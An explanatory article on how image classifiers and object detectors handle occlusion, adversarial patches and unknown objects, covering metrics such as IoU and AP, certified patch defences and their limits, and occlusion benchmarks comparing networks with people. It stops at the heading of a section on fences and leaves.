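# Defending image classifiers and object detectors against occlusion, adversarial patches and unknown objects

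## Image classifiers, object detectors and local changes to an image

Image classifiers and object detectors are computer programs that report what is in a picture. Nearly all of them today are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using numbers learned from pictures that people have labelled. Hospitals use them on medical scans, security firms use them on surveillance video, and carmakers use them on camera images to trigger emergency braking. These programs can fail when only a small part of the picture differs from what their training prepared them for. For example, a parked van may cover half a pedestrian, a sticker may carry a pattern computed to cause a mistake, or an object may belong to none of the categories in the training data.

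### What a classifier and a detector return

A classifier assigns one label to the whole image. It scores every class on a fixed list and returns the class with the highest score. The usual measure of its quality is clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images it labels correctly.

A detector has to name each object in an image and locate it, tasks that *Occlusion Handling in Generic Object Detection* (Saleh, Szénási and Vámossy, 2021) calls classification and localisation. It outputs a list in which each entry, in the notation of *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues), holds a rectangular box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many entries are weak guesses, so whoever runs the detector sets a confidence threshold, typically between 0.5 and 0.7, and the software discards every box that scores lower. A low threshold lets through more real objects but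 also more false detections. In preliminary runs by Wang and colleagues, the detector YOLOv3 found 8,366 of 8,939 people in a set of photographs with the threshold at 0.025, but only 6,075 with it at 0.15.

Scoring a detector also requires a measure of how well two boxes overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator has drawn a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall around a pedestrian. A predicted box of the same size, shifted 10 pixels sideways, shares 3,000 pixels with it, and together the two cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. That passes a common threshold of 0.5. If a parked car hides all but the top 40 pixels of the pedestrian and the detector draws its box tightly around the visible part, the IoU with the whole-body box drops to 0.4, and the prediction fails even though the detector found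 the person.

Detectors usually produce several boxes for one object, and they also use IoU to remove the duplicates. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes the usual procedure, non-maximum suppression. The program keeps the box with the highest confidence score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

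### Average precision, with an example

The most common score for a detector is average precision (AP), which is based on three counts described in *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021). A box that meets the IoU threshold is a true positive, a box that falls below it is a false positive, and an annotated object that the detector missed is a false negative. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that it found.

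Both numbers move with the confidence threshold. To compare detectors without fixing one threshold, testers sort the boxes by confidence and recompute precision and recall after each. Take a tiny test set with four pedestrians, for which a detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
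| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The older way of turning this into one number, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes step by step, uses eleven recall levels from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.1. At each level, the tester takes the highest precision that the detector reached at that recall or higher. Here the six levels from 0 to 0.5 get 1.00, the levels 0.6 and 0.7 get 0.75, and the last three get 0 because the detector never found the remaining pedestrian. AP is then (6 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0) / 11, or about 0.68. With several classes, testers average the AP of each and often call the result mAP.

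COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with 80 object classes, has a stricter scoring procedure. It uses 101 recall levels and averages results over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Terven and Cordova-Esparza warn that this makes COCO scores hard to compare with those from the older procedure.

AP can also stay the same after a dangerous change. Suppose a sticker on a pedestrian's coat lowers the confidence of the pedestrian's box from 0.60 to 0.35. The order of the five boxes doesn't change, so AP is still 0.68, but a car whose software discards boxes below 0.5 would now miss the pedestrian. The example is artificial, but real attacks also lower confidence scores. According to Wang and colleagues, existing patches usually push the score below the ordinary threshold but cannot push it down to about 0.1.

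### How a network processes a picture

Most image classifiers and object detectors are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image, so each number in the first layer depends on one small area. Later layers combine neighbouring numbers and shrink the grid, so each number depends on a wider area. The first YOLO detector, as Terven and Cordova-Esparza describe it, has 24 such layers, which reduce an image of 448 by 448 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Two further layers, in which every output depends on every input, then produce 30 numbers per cell, enough for two boxes and 20 class scores. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers. (The technical literature calls these tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial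 patches.) In every layer, an operation called attention updates each tile's list with a weighted mix of all the tiles' lists. A sticker therefore changes only a few neighbouring numbers in the first layer of a convolutional network, and its effect spreads in later layers, while in a vision transformer it can affect every tile's list from the first layer on.

### Faint changes everywhere, strong changes in one place

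Much of the research on deliberately caused errors concerns changes that nobody would notice. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that a human considers close to the original and labels the same way, but that the model labels differently. In the classic setting, the attacker may alter every pixel, but only slightly. A common limit is 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. The altered image x must satisfy ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, where x* is the original, the double bars measure the size of the difference, and ε is the limit.

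An adversarial patch, a local pattern optimised to make a model err, is restricted in the opposite way. It leaves most of the image unchanged but can change the pixels in one region a great deal. The defence paper *PBCAT* (2025), for instance, allows changes there as large as the full brightness range.

An attacker can make a local change with a printed sticker, but a faint change to the whole image is much harder to produce physically. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* that a whole-image change would require altering everything in the camera's field of view, so in practice the attacker would have to break into the system itself. A shift of 8 brightness steps is also easily lost in printing errors, shadows and camera noise, and the pattern would have to line up with the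 sensor pixel by pixel while the camera moves. A bold pattern on a sticker is much more likely to survive these conditions.

Strong local changes can also happen by accident. Mud on a lens or a van parked at the kerb covers one part of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. Fog and sensor noise naturally alter every pixel, but they are extremely unlikely to form the particular faint pattern to which a given network is most sensitive.

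The division is not perfect. The physical attacks listed in the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues are mostly patches, stickers and clothing, but they also include projected light, camera tampering and sound.

### Three road scenes

A parked car that half hides a pedestrian is an occluder, an ordinary object that covers part of what the camera should record, without anyone intending harm. Safety tests routinely include such scenes. *Front crash prevention*, a test programme of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), includes a scenario in which a child runs into the road where parked vehicles obstruct the view, as the test car approaches at 12 and 25 miles per hour. The US rule on automatic braking also contains an obstructed-pedestrian scenario, which NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected.

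NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. According to its notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its system detected the child and slowed the car, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, opened its own inquiry but has not yet named a probable cause, so the crash should not be classed as a detection failure. A detector cannot find a person until some part of them is visible, so a car can brake too late even when its detector works perfectly.

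The second scene is a stop sign with a sticker on it, which someone may have put there to cause an error. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an early demonstration in which researchers defeated a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. It describes detectors as a harder target because the pattern has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes and work across distances, angles and lighting. Printed patches for signs are typically squares, circles or grids, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that making them effective tends to make them conspicuous as well. A human driver would still recognise the sign. An ordinary sticker can also lower the confidence score by covering some of the letters, and the detector's output does not show whether the sticker was an attack.

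In the last scene, a dashcam films something unfamiliar on the road, such as a mattress or a fallen piece of machinery. The object is uncovered and nobody has tampered with it, but the model was not trained to name its class. Researchers call this an unknown object. A plain classifier still has to return one of its known labels. A detector may assign the object a wrong class or return no box at all, which is the same output it should give for an empty road. Video helps somewhat, since the object grows from frame to frame as the car approaches.

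### Attackers, tests and proofs

Only the stop sign involves an attacker, and how bad the result can be depends on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Researchers make this strong assumption to study the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally and can at most submit images and observe the outputs. Even so, NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use the same attack on the real target.

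The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. For classifiers, testers normally count only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so that they don't credit the attack with mistakes the model would make anyway. A printed patch has no single success rate because, as *AdvScene* (2026) stresses, its pattern is fixed once it is put up, but its effect varies with distance, pose and surroundings. In trials by Wang and colleagues, a printed patch 28 centimetres square succeeded against an undefended YOLOv3 in 29.7% of cases at one metre and 23.4% at three metres. A defence that reduces such a rate to 2% is useful, but the attack already failed in more than 70% of cases without it.

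A fair test of a defence has to include an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of that defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says the attacker should build it after the defence has been completely specified, restricted only by the agreed limits on the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed tailored attacks against thirteen published defences, and according to NIST's summary all thirteen were broken. Against a later defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a standard package of attacks reached a success rate of 52% on small photographs from 100 classes, while the adaptive attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) exceeded 85%. These results mostly concern faint changes to the whole image, but patch defences need adaptive tests too, because an attacker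 who knows that a defence looks for the typical marks of a patch can try to make one without them.

A tested defence has withstood the attacks somebody tried, while a proved defence comes with a mathematical argument that covers every change in a stated set, including changes nobody has thought of. For a classifier f, a picture with correct label y* and a set X of allowed altered versions, the proof must show that f gives the label y* to every x in X. Nakagawa and colleagues check this by asking, for each wrong class, how far its score can rise above the correct class's score anywhere in X. If the maximum difference is zero or less, no allowed change can produce that wrong label.

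The exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so the method replaces X with a larger, simpler set. A proof for the larger set also holds for X, but a failed proof is inconclusive because the picture that caused the failure may lie outside X. In experiments with images of digits, the best version of the method verified 91% of the samples on a model trained to resist attacks, while earlier methods verified at most 70%. The other 9% were neither proven safe nor shown to be vulnerable. The attacker in these experiments could alter only a limited number of pixel blocks, each by up to a fixed amount, so the proofs do not cover a sticker that changes the picture more strongly.

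## The patch threat model and the real cases it covers

Proofs that a defense works against stickers rely on the patch threat model, which assumes that a few pixels in an image can take any value and the rest stay unchanged. Researchers devised the model for attacks, but it also covers many images in which something harmless, such as a leaf, blocks part of the view.

### The set of allowed images

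Let x be the image that the camera would have recorded without the patch. Let P be a grid of the same width and height, with a 1 at every pixel inside the patch region and a 0 everywhere else, and let z be any image at all. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where P is 0, x′ equals x. Where P is 1, x′ equals z, which the attacker chooses freely. Take a strip of six pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and let P be 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The altered strip is 10, 20, ?, ?, 50, 60, and each question mark can be any value from 0 to 255.

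The attacker can usually choose where to put the patch as well, so the model also needs a family 𝒫 of permitted regions. The full set of allowed images is then

A(x) = { (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z : P in 𝒫, z any image }.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defines the attack this way, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still uses that definition. Wang and colleagues apply it to detectors. A(x) includes the unmodified image x, because the attacker can choose z = x.

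### Size, shape, number and position

The defender has to specify 𝒫 before proving anything. The most common choice is a single square of 32 by 32 pixels anywhere in an image of 224 by 224. The square covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. Its left edge can be in any of 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 columns and its top edge in any of 193 rows, so it has 193² = 37,249 possible positions. At each position, a colour patch with 256 levels per channel has 256³⁰⁷² possible contents, a number with 7,399 digits, which is too many to test one by one.

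A guarantee for a given square also holds for smaller ones, because the attacker can leave some pixels unchanged. It does not hold if the real patch is even slightly larger. Defenders can allow a margin, but this lowers certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a proof that holds for every allowed patch. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs from 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy of 62.1% for 32-pixel squares, 46.1% for 64-pixel squares and 20.5% for 112-pixel squares, which fill a quarter of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) covers a similar range, from 16 to 112 pixels.

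Defences that mask, or blank out, parts of the image have a weakness: they need to know the patch's size and shape in advance. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls this requirement impractical, although its own experiments also use one square patch. *CertMask* (2025) leaves patches of unknown size to future work. The program by Wang and colleagues assumes nothing about the size, shape or number of patches, but it comes without a proof.

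Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a guarantee for squares also covers any other shape that fits inside the square. A strip of tape 2 pixels high and 224 pixels long has only 448 pixels, fewer than half as many as the 32-pixel square, but it is too long to fit inside that square. Xiang and colleagues covered strips by letting the attacker use any rectangle with at most 1% of the image's pixels, and showed that each of these fits inside one of six larger rectangles. With this broader guarantee, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only a 1% square.

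Most published guarantees cover only one patch. Two 32-pixel squares can be placed in about 694 million pairs of positions. In the same test by Xiang and colleagues, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against one 2% square, although the number of altered pixels was about the same. An even stronger attacker could change 1,024 pixels scattered over the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes the patch model as a special case of the ℓ₀ model, which limits only how many pixels change. A guarantee for a 32-pixel square therefore does not cover the same number of scattered pixels, such as specks of snow.

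Proofs normally cover patches anywhere in the image, including on top of the object. Real attackers often have less choice of position. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) confines its patches to bus shelter panels and billboards, where someone could pay for or hijack the space. A defender could exclude all other positions from 𝒫 and get a stronger result, but this is risky if the attacker can also put patches elsewhere. Attacks restricted to certain positions can still succeed. Chiang and colleagues broke two earlier defences with patches placed only in the corners of the image.

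The patch region also changes as the camera moves. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide at 20 metres is about 64 pixels wide at 10 metres. If the system classifies whole frames, the sticker outgrows the permitted square as the camera approaches. If the system first crops the sign and scales the crop to a fixed size, the sticker keeps roughly the same share of the picture. Because of these changes, *AdvScene* tests a patch by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions and rendering it from many viewpoints and distances.

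### From attackers to leaves

A defended model g has certified recovery on an image x if it returns the same label whatever a permitted patch contains, that is, if g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x).

Suppose a leaf sticks to a stop sign. Let x′ be the photograph with the leaf and x the photograph the camera would have taken at the same moment without it. If the leaf lies inside a permitted region and nothing outside that region has changed, then x′ belongs to A(x), because an attacker could have chosen a picture of exactly this leaf as z. The proof covers every z, so it covers the leaf. The same reasoning applies to a dirt spot or a foreign object, whether or not anyone meant to cause an error.

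Huang, Ma and Li (2021), in *PatchCensor*, argue explicitly that the patch model also covers natural changes, such as a blurred part of the lens, an occluder or an object that was absent from the training data. They note that the same argument does not work for faint changes to the whole image. Proofs against those changes limit how strongly each pixel can change, and natural changes can exceed that limit. The patch model limits only the region that changes, whether the cause is an attack or an accident.

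Robustness across all of A(x) implies robustness to leaves, but the reverse does not hold. A classifier that has classified images correctly despite 10,000 different leaves may still fail on an optimised sticker, because the leaves are a tiny and unusually easy sample of A(x).

The guarantee applies to x, the picture without the leaf, which the camera never took. A certified accuracy of 62.1% means that no permitted patch can cause an error on about 62 of every 100 test images. On the other 38, the leaf may or may not be harmless. When a photograph comes in from the road, nobody knows which group its leafless version would have been in. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual masking method can never certify a patched image that fools the underlying classifier, even if the clean version was certifiable. Their own method can, but so far only for a minority of images (35.1% on ImageNet with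 a 16-pixel patch). It too assumes that every incoming picture is either clean or a clean picture with a permitted patch added.

### When the argument fails

Even a leaf can cover more of an image than the patch threat model usually allows. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) digitally pasted maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five road signs. The leaves covered between 10% and 50% of the sign, and a search over positions and eight rotations looked for the most damaging placement. Ten of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf changed the label. The maple leaf turned the stop sign into a pedestrian crossing, while no leaf changed the label of the yield sign. Because the search picked the worst placement, the result shows how large a harmful leaf can be, but not how often a falling leaf would change a label by chance. If the sign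 fills a 224-pixel image, a square with 10% of its area is 71 pixels wide and one with 50% is 158 pixels wide. Both are larger than the usual 32-pixel square, and a van that hides half a pedestrian exceeds it by even more.

Huang and colleagues note that natural objects often exceed 2% of the image, so they tried squares of up to 25%. Their method provides certified detection, a weaker guarantee under which the program may raise a warning instead of recovering the label. On German traffic signs, certified accuracy fell from 70.3% with 2% squares to 28.3% with 25% squares, even with extra training on partly blanked images. Without that training, certified accuracy with 25% squares was 6.7%. They suggest that the method performs poorly here because a sign fills most of its picture, so a large blank square is likely to remove important details.

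The model also requires every pixel outside P to stay the same, which is rarely the case with solid objects. A branch in front of a sign casts a shadow on it. A bright object can make the camera's automatic exposure darken the whole frame. Even a flat sticker can alter pixels just beyond its edge, because JPEG compression processes the picture in small blocks. A margin of several pixels around the sticker covers the changes from compression, and a larger region may cover both a branch and its shadow, but neither helps with a change in exposure.

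Some attackers use light on purpose. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a round mirror threw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier read it as 80. In another attack, flickering LEDs put stripes across the captured image by exploiting the way many cameras read their sensors row by row. The stripes are invisible to people and cover far too much of the image to fit inside a small square. A reflective sticker that lights up only in a car's headlights fits the patch model better, as long as its glare stays inside the permitted region.

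Patterned clothing and car wraps cover most of an object's surface, so they are too large for P at close range but may fit at a distance. For example, a pedestrian in a patterned coat who is 30 pixels tall lies entirely inside a 32-pixel square. This makes defense harder, because the attacker can then replace every pixel of the pedestrian.

No defence can give a useful guarantee in that situation, whatever network or algorithm it uses. Let x be an image of a road with the distant pedestrian, and let w be identical except that nobody is on the road. The two images differ only inside one permitted region, so w belongs to A(x). If a model correctly classifies x as "pedestrian" and has certified recovery there, it must also classify w as "pedestrian", which is wrong. The same problem arises with a small speed-limit sign if the first digit fits inside P, because an attacker can turn 30 into 80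 by changing only that digit.

The label must therefore be identifiable from the rest of the image, whichever permitted region the patch covers. Wang and colleagues assume in their threat model that the patch never hides the object completely. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of object size by shrinking small photographs from 32 to 20 pixels across and padding them back to their original size. Against a 5-pixel square, the certified accuracy of two older recovery methods fell from 53.2% to 10.8% and from 51.9% to 1.0%. Part of this drop occurs because these methods combine votes from small pieces of the image and get little information from the padding. The certified accuracy of Huang and colleagues' own detection method, which uses nearly the whole image for each prediction, fell less, from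 88.9% to 66.6%.

### Ignoring a region and reporting what is in it

Unknown objects are the hardest case, even when they fit inside P and cast no shadow. Suppose a classifier labels each frame "clear road" or "blocked road", and x shows the empty road. A(x) then includes an image with a printed pattern stuck to the asphalt and another with a mattress lying in the same place. Certified recovery on x makes the output independent of what P contains, so the classifier must answer "clear road" for both images. That answer is correct for the printed pattern but dangerous for the mattress, which the classifier should report.

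Certified detection looks like a way out, and Huang and colleagues suggest using it to find abnormal objects. The exact definition, which *CrossCert* (2024) sets out, is less encouraging. Let v(x′) be true when the program raises a warning. An image x has certified detection if, for every x′ in A(x),

g(x′) ≠ g(x) implies v(x′) = true.

The program must warn if the patch changes the label. If the mattress leaves the label at "clear road", the guarantee does not require a warning. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), an early method of this kind, gives the same guarantee. After someone adds a sticker to a certified image, the program either returns the original class or flags the image.

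Such a program might still warn about the mattress. In the usual design, it blanks out one region after another and raises an alarm if any of the resulting labels differs from the label of the full image. But if the mattress has no effect on the network's output, all the labels agree and the program raises no alarm. The program is therefore most likely to miss unknown objects that don't affect the network's output. These are also the objects a driver most needs to be warned about. An alarm alone also doesn't show whether a sticker or a hazard caused it. Huang and colleagues tested larger squares on ordinary classification images, so their experiments don't show how well the method finds unknown objects.

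Excessive stability has caused measurable errors elsewhere. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range. They altered digits within that limit until people read them differently. The classifier agreed with people on 12% of the images altered by hand and 60% of those altered by an automated method. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turned one digit into another.

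That experiment tested changes across the whole image. The same problem arises more easily in the patch model, which sets no limit on the strength of the change and lets a patch replace an entire object. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a measure of distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A simple rule about size and shape is unlikely to do better at separating harmless patches from hazards.

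A detector can at least report an extra object, but the same choice arises. *PatchDEMUX*, which covers classifiers that return several labels per image, notes that a patch can add false labels as well as remove true ones. Gupta and Passerone describe road-coloured posters that made detectors report objects that were not there. A detector that ignored the poster's location would avoid this error but would miss a real object that appeared there. Useful guarantees for detectors are therefore narrower. For instance, one might ensure that a detector still finds an object that was already there, without preventing it from reporting new ones.

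The table below assumes one 32-pixel square anywhere in a 224-pixel image. "Covered" means the guarantee applies whenever the model was certified on the same view without the added object or pattern.

| Real case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One small sticker on a stop sign | Covered | It fits inside the square, and the rest of the sign is enough to identify it. |
| One small dirt spot on the lens | Covered | Its content does not matter, provided that the square also contains its blurred edge. |
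| Several stickers on one sign | Partly covered | They must all fit into one square, or the family must permit several patches. |
| A leaf on a road sign | Partly covered | Small leaves fit. One that hides 10% of a sign filling the image is already too large. |
| A printed pattern on a billboard | Partly covered | It fits while the billboard is far away, but outgrows the square as the car approaches. |
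| A parked van hiding half a pedestrian | Not covered | The van is too large, and too little of the pedestrian may remain visible. |
| LED light that puts stripes across a sign | Not covered | The stripes change pixels far outside any single small square. |
| Patterned clothing or a car wrap | Not covered | Up close the pattern is too large. Far away the square can hide the whole person or car. |
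| A mattress on the road | Not covered | Even if it fits, the model can keep the label "clear road" and give no warning. |

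## How natural occlusion lowers accuracy

Objects in traffic are often partly hidden. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) notes that more than 70% of the pedestrians in the Caltech Pedestrian videos, a widely used test collection, are partly hidden in at least one frame. Almost none of these occluders are meant to cause errors, but they still lower accuracy in several ways at once.

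### What an occluder does to a network

Occlusion lowers accuracy partly by removing evidence. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the network has to recognise a person from the head, arms and torso. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of hiding different body parts, using about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight detectors tested, had a miss rate 9.6 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible. For the right shoulder, the difference was 7.6 points. Across the detectors, hidden legs did more harm than hidden heads. This doesn't prove that legs are more informative, because a car that hides a knee usually hides the rest of the leg too, whereas an eye counts as hidden whenever the person looks away, even if the rest of the head is visible.

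An occluder also adds its own features to the image. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a cat in front of a vehicle. The cat's fur activates the parts of the network that respond to fur, which distorts the result. A plain grey rectangle that hides just as much triggers fewer misleading responses. *OASIC* (2026) likewise found that vegetation and rubble did more damage than smoke or grey areas.

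The size of this effect depends on the network. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) covered more than half of each object with a box. ResNeXt, a convolutional network, labelled 57.4% of the pictures correctly when the boxes were black and 26.7% when they had a zebra print. Swin, a vision transformer, scored 78.5% and 76.2%. Zebra was one of the 23 possible labels, so the print may have pushed the networks towards that wrong answer.

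Detectors can also lose an object when the occluder belongs to the same class, which Saleh and colleagues call intra-class occlusion. If two pedestrians stand one behind the other and their boxes have an IoU of 0.6, non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5 treats the boxes as duplicates and keeps only one, even though the network found both people. Merging can also happen before this step. In dense crowds, *DensePed-Lite* (2026) found that a standard detector's response formed one diffuse blob over several neighbouring people.

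Finally, the detector may find the object but give it too little confidence. For one partly hidden pedestrian, Gilroy and colleagues got correct boxes from two detectors, Faster R-CNN with 88% confidence and SSD with only about 20%. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would discard SSD's box. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results, the detector ALFNet missed 7.2% of pedestrians when every box counted, but 43.9% with a threshold of 0.5. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 1.2% to 8.1%.

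### Why occlusion levels are hard to compare

A claim that a detector finds 70% of "heavily occluded" pedestrians means little without the definition of "heavy". Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022), in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, collected the definitions used by the main benchmarks. Under these, a pedestrian who is 38% hidden can fall into almost any category:

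| Benchmark | Categories by share hidden | A pedestrian 38% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | low 10–40%, moderate 40–80%, strong above 80% | low |
| Daimler Tsinghua | low below 10%, partial 10–40%, heavy 41–80% | partial |
| CityPersons | reasonable up to 35%, heavy 35–75% | heavy |
| Caltech Pedestrian | partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80% | heavy |
| KITTI | no percentages | depends on the annotator |

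The occlusion percentages are rough. CityPersons annotators draw a line from a person's head to their feet, guessing the position of whatever they can't see, and a program turns the line into a full-body box of fixed proportions. The annotators also draw a box around the visible part, and the occlusion level is the fraction of the full-body box's area that this second box doesn't cover. If a lamp post hides a strip down the middle of a person, the visible box still spans the whole body, so the measured level is close to zero.

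Gilroy and colleagues replaced guesswork with a procedure for calculating how much of a person is hidden. One network locates 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders and knees, and gives each a visibility score. A second network outlines the visible person, and a point counts as visible only if its score is high enough and it lies inside the outline. The program then groups the points into body parts and adds up their fixed shares of the body's surface, adapted from a rule doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. The head counts for 9%, the upper and lower torso for 18% each, each half of an arm for 4.5% and each half of a leg for 9%. A car that hides the lower torso and both legs therefore hides 18 + 4 × 9 = 54% of the body.

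On 200 images with pasted occluders, this scale followed the true share of hidden pixels more closely than the CityPersons method. It is still coarse, since it counts each body part as either entirely visible or entirely hidden. It also counts an arm behind the person's own back as hidden, so a level above zero doesn't always mean something is in front of the person.

### Seven detectors at ten levels

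Gilroy and colleagues used this scale to sort 820 pedestrians in 724 images into ten levels, from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden, with at least 55 pedestrians in each. Some images had real occluders and others had pasted ones. They ran seven detectors trained on COCO and required an IoU of at least 0.5 for a correct detection.

| Detector | AP over all levels | Effect of rising occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 0.533 | best of the seven up to 80% hidden |
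| SSDlite | 0.464 | still finds most people at 60%, with very many false boxes |
| SSD | 0.412 | same pattern as SSDlite |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.411 | best of the seven above 80% hidden |
| R-FCN | 0.411 | better than SSD above 60% hidden |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.398 | finds fewer people than Mask R-CNN above 40% hidden |
| RetinaNet | 0.361 | finds steadily fewer people from 30% hidden |

For most of the detectors, the share of pedestrians found began to fall clearly once more than half of the body was hidden. Accuracy fell as occlusion increased, whether or not the head was visible.

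SSDlite's second place overstates how useful it would be in a car, because the two SSD models produced roughly 100 times as many false boxes as Faster R-CNN. False boxes barely lower AP if they score lower than the correct ones, but a car has to either act on them or discard them along with any correct boxes that score equally low.

### Classifiers compared with people

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because occlusion leaves both people and networks with less visual information. Human accuracy on the same images is a rough guide to how much of the loss a better network could avoid.

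In 2019, people appeared to be much better than convolutional networks at recognising occluded vehicles. Zhu and colleagues used 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, each with two to four unrelated objects pasted over the vehicle. In 77% of the pictures, the pasted objects hid between 60% and 80% of the vehicle. Three convolutional networks correctly labelled 90% to 95% of the clean pictures but only 50.0% to 62.6% of the occluded ones. A model that first detected parts, such as number plates, and then checked whether their positions fitted a known vehicle reached 67.0% on the occluded pictures, while people scored 93.3%.

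The human figure is too high for a fair comparison, though. People typed their answers freely, and the researchers excluded 5,359 that matched none of the five categories or more than one, while the networks always had to pick one of the five. If all the excluded answers counted as errors, human accuracy would be about 73%.

Kassaw and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks and real occluders. Their IRUO collection contains 88,000 pictures of objects, cropped from videos, at three occlusion levels. They trained the networks only on unobstructed objects. Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a set of 552 with no small or blurred objects. The researchers excluded the two people who did much worse than others on the same pictures.

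| | Not hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNeXt (convolutional) | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| VGG-16 (older convolutional) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet (built for occlusion) | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Swin was almost as accurate as people at every level of occlusion. Each column covers only 184 pictures, so the 2.8-point gap in the last column is about five pictures. Most of the difference between the networks existed without occlusion, and the network designed for hidden objects was the least accurate. The simplest way to get a classifier that handles occlusion may therefore be to choose one that classifies well in general.

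Tests with artificial occluders underestimate how much real occlusion lowers accuracy. On the full test set, Swin's accuracy was 89.4% for unobstructed objects. With more than half of the object hidden, it was 78.9% for black boxes, 73.1% for pasted objects and 59.7% for real occluders. Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the images other than occlusion. The researchers added the artificial occluders to clean pictures, whereas the objects with real occluders come from different video frames and may also be smaller or more blurred. When small and blurred objects were excluded, Swin lost 17 points between the lowest and highest occlusion levels, compared with 30 on the full set. The artificial tests ranked the networks in nearly the same order as the real one, so they are useful for choosing a network, though not for predicting its error rate on the road.

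### Fences and leaves

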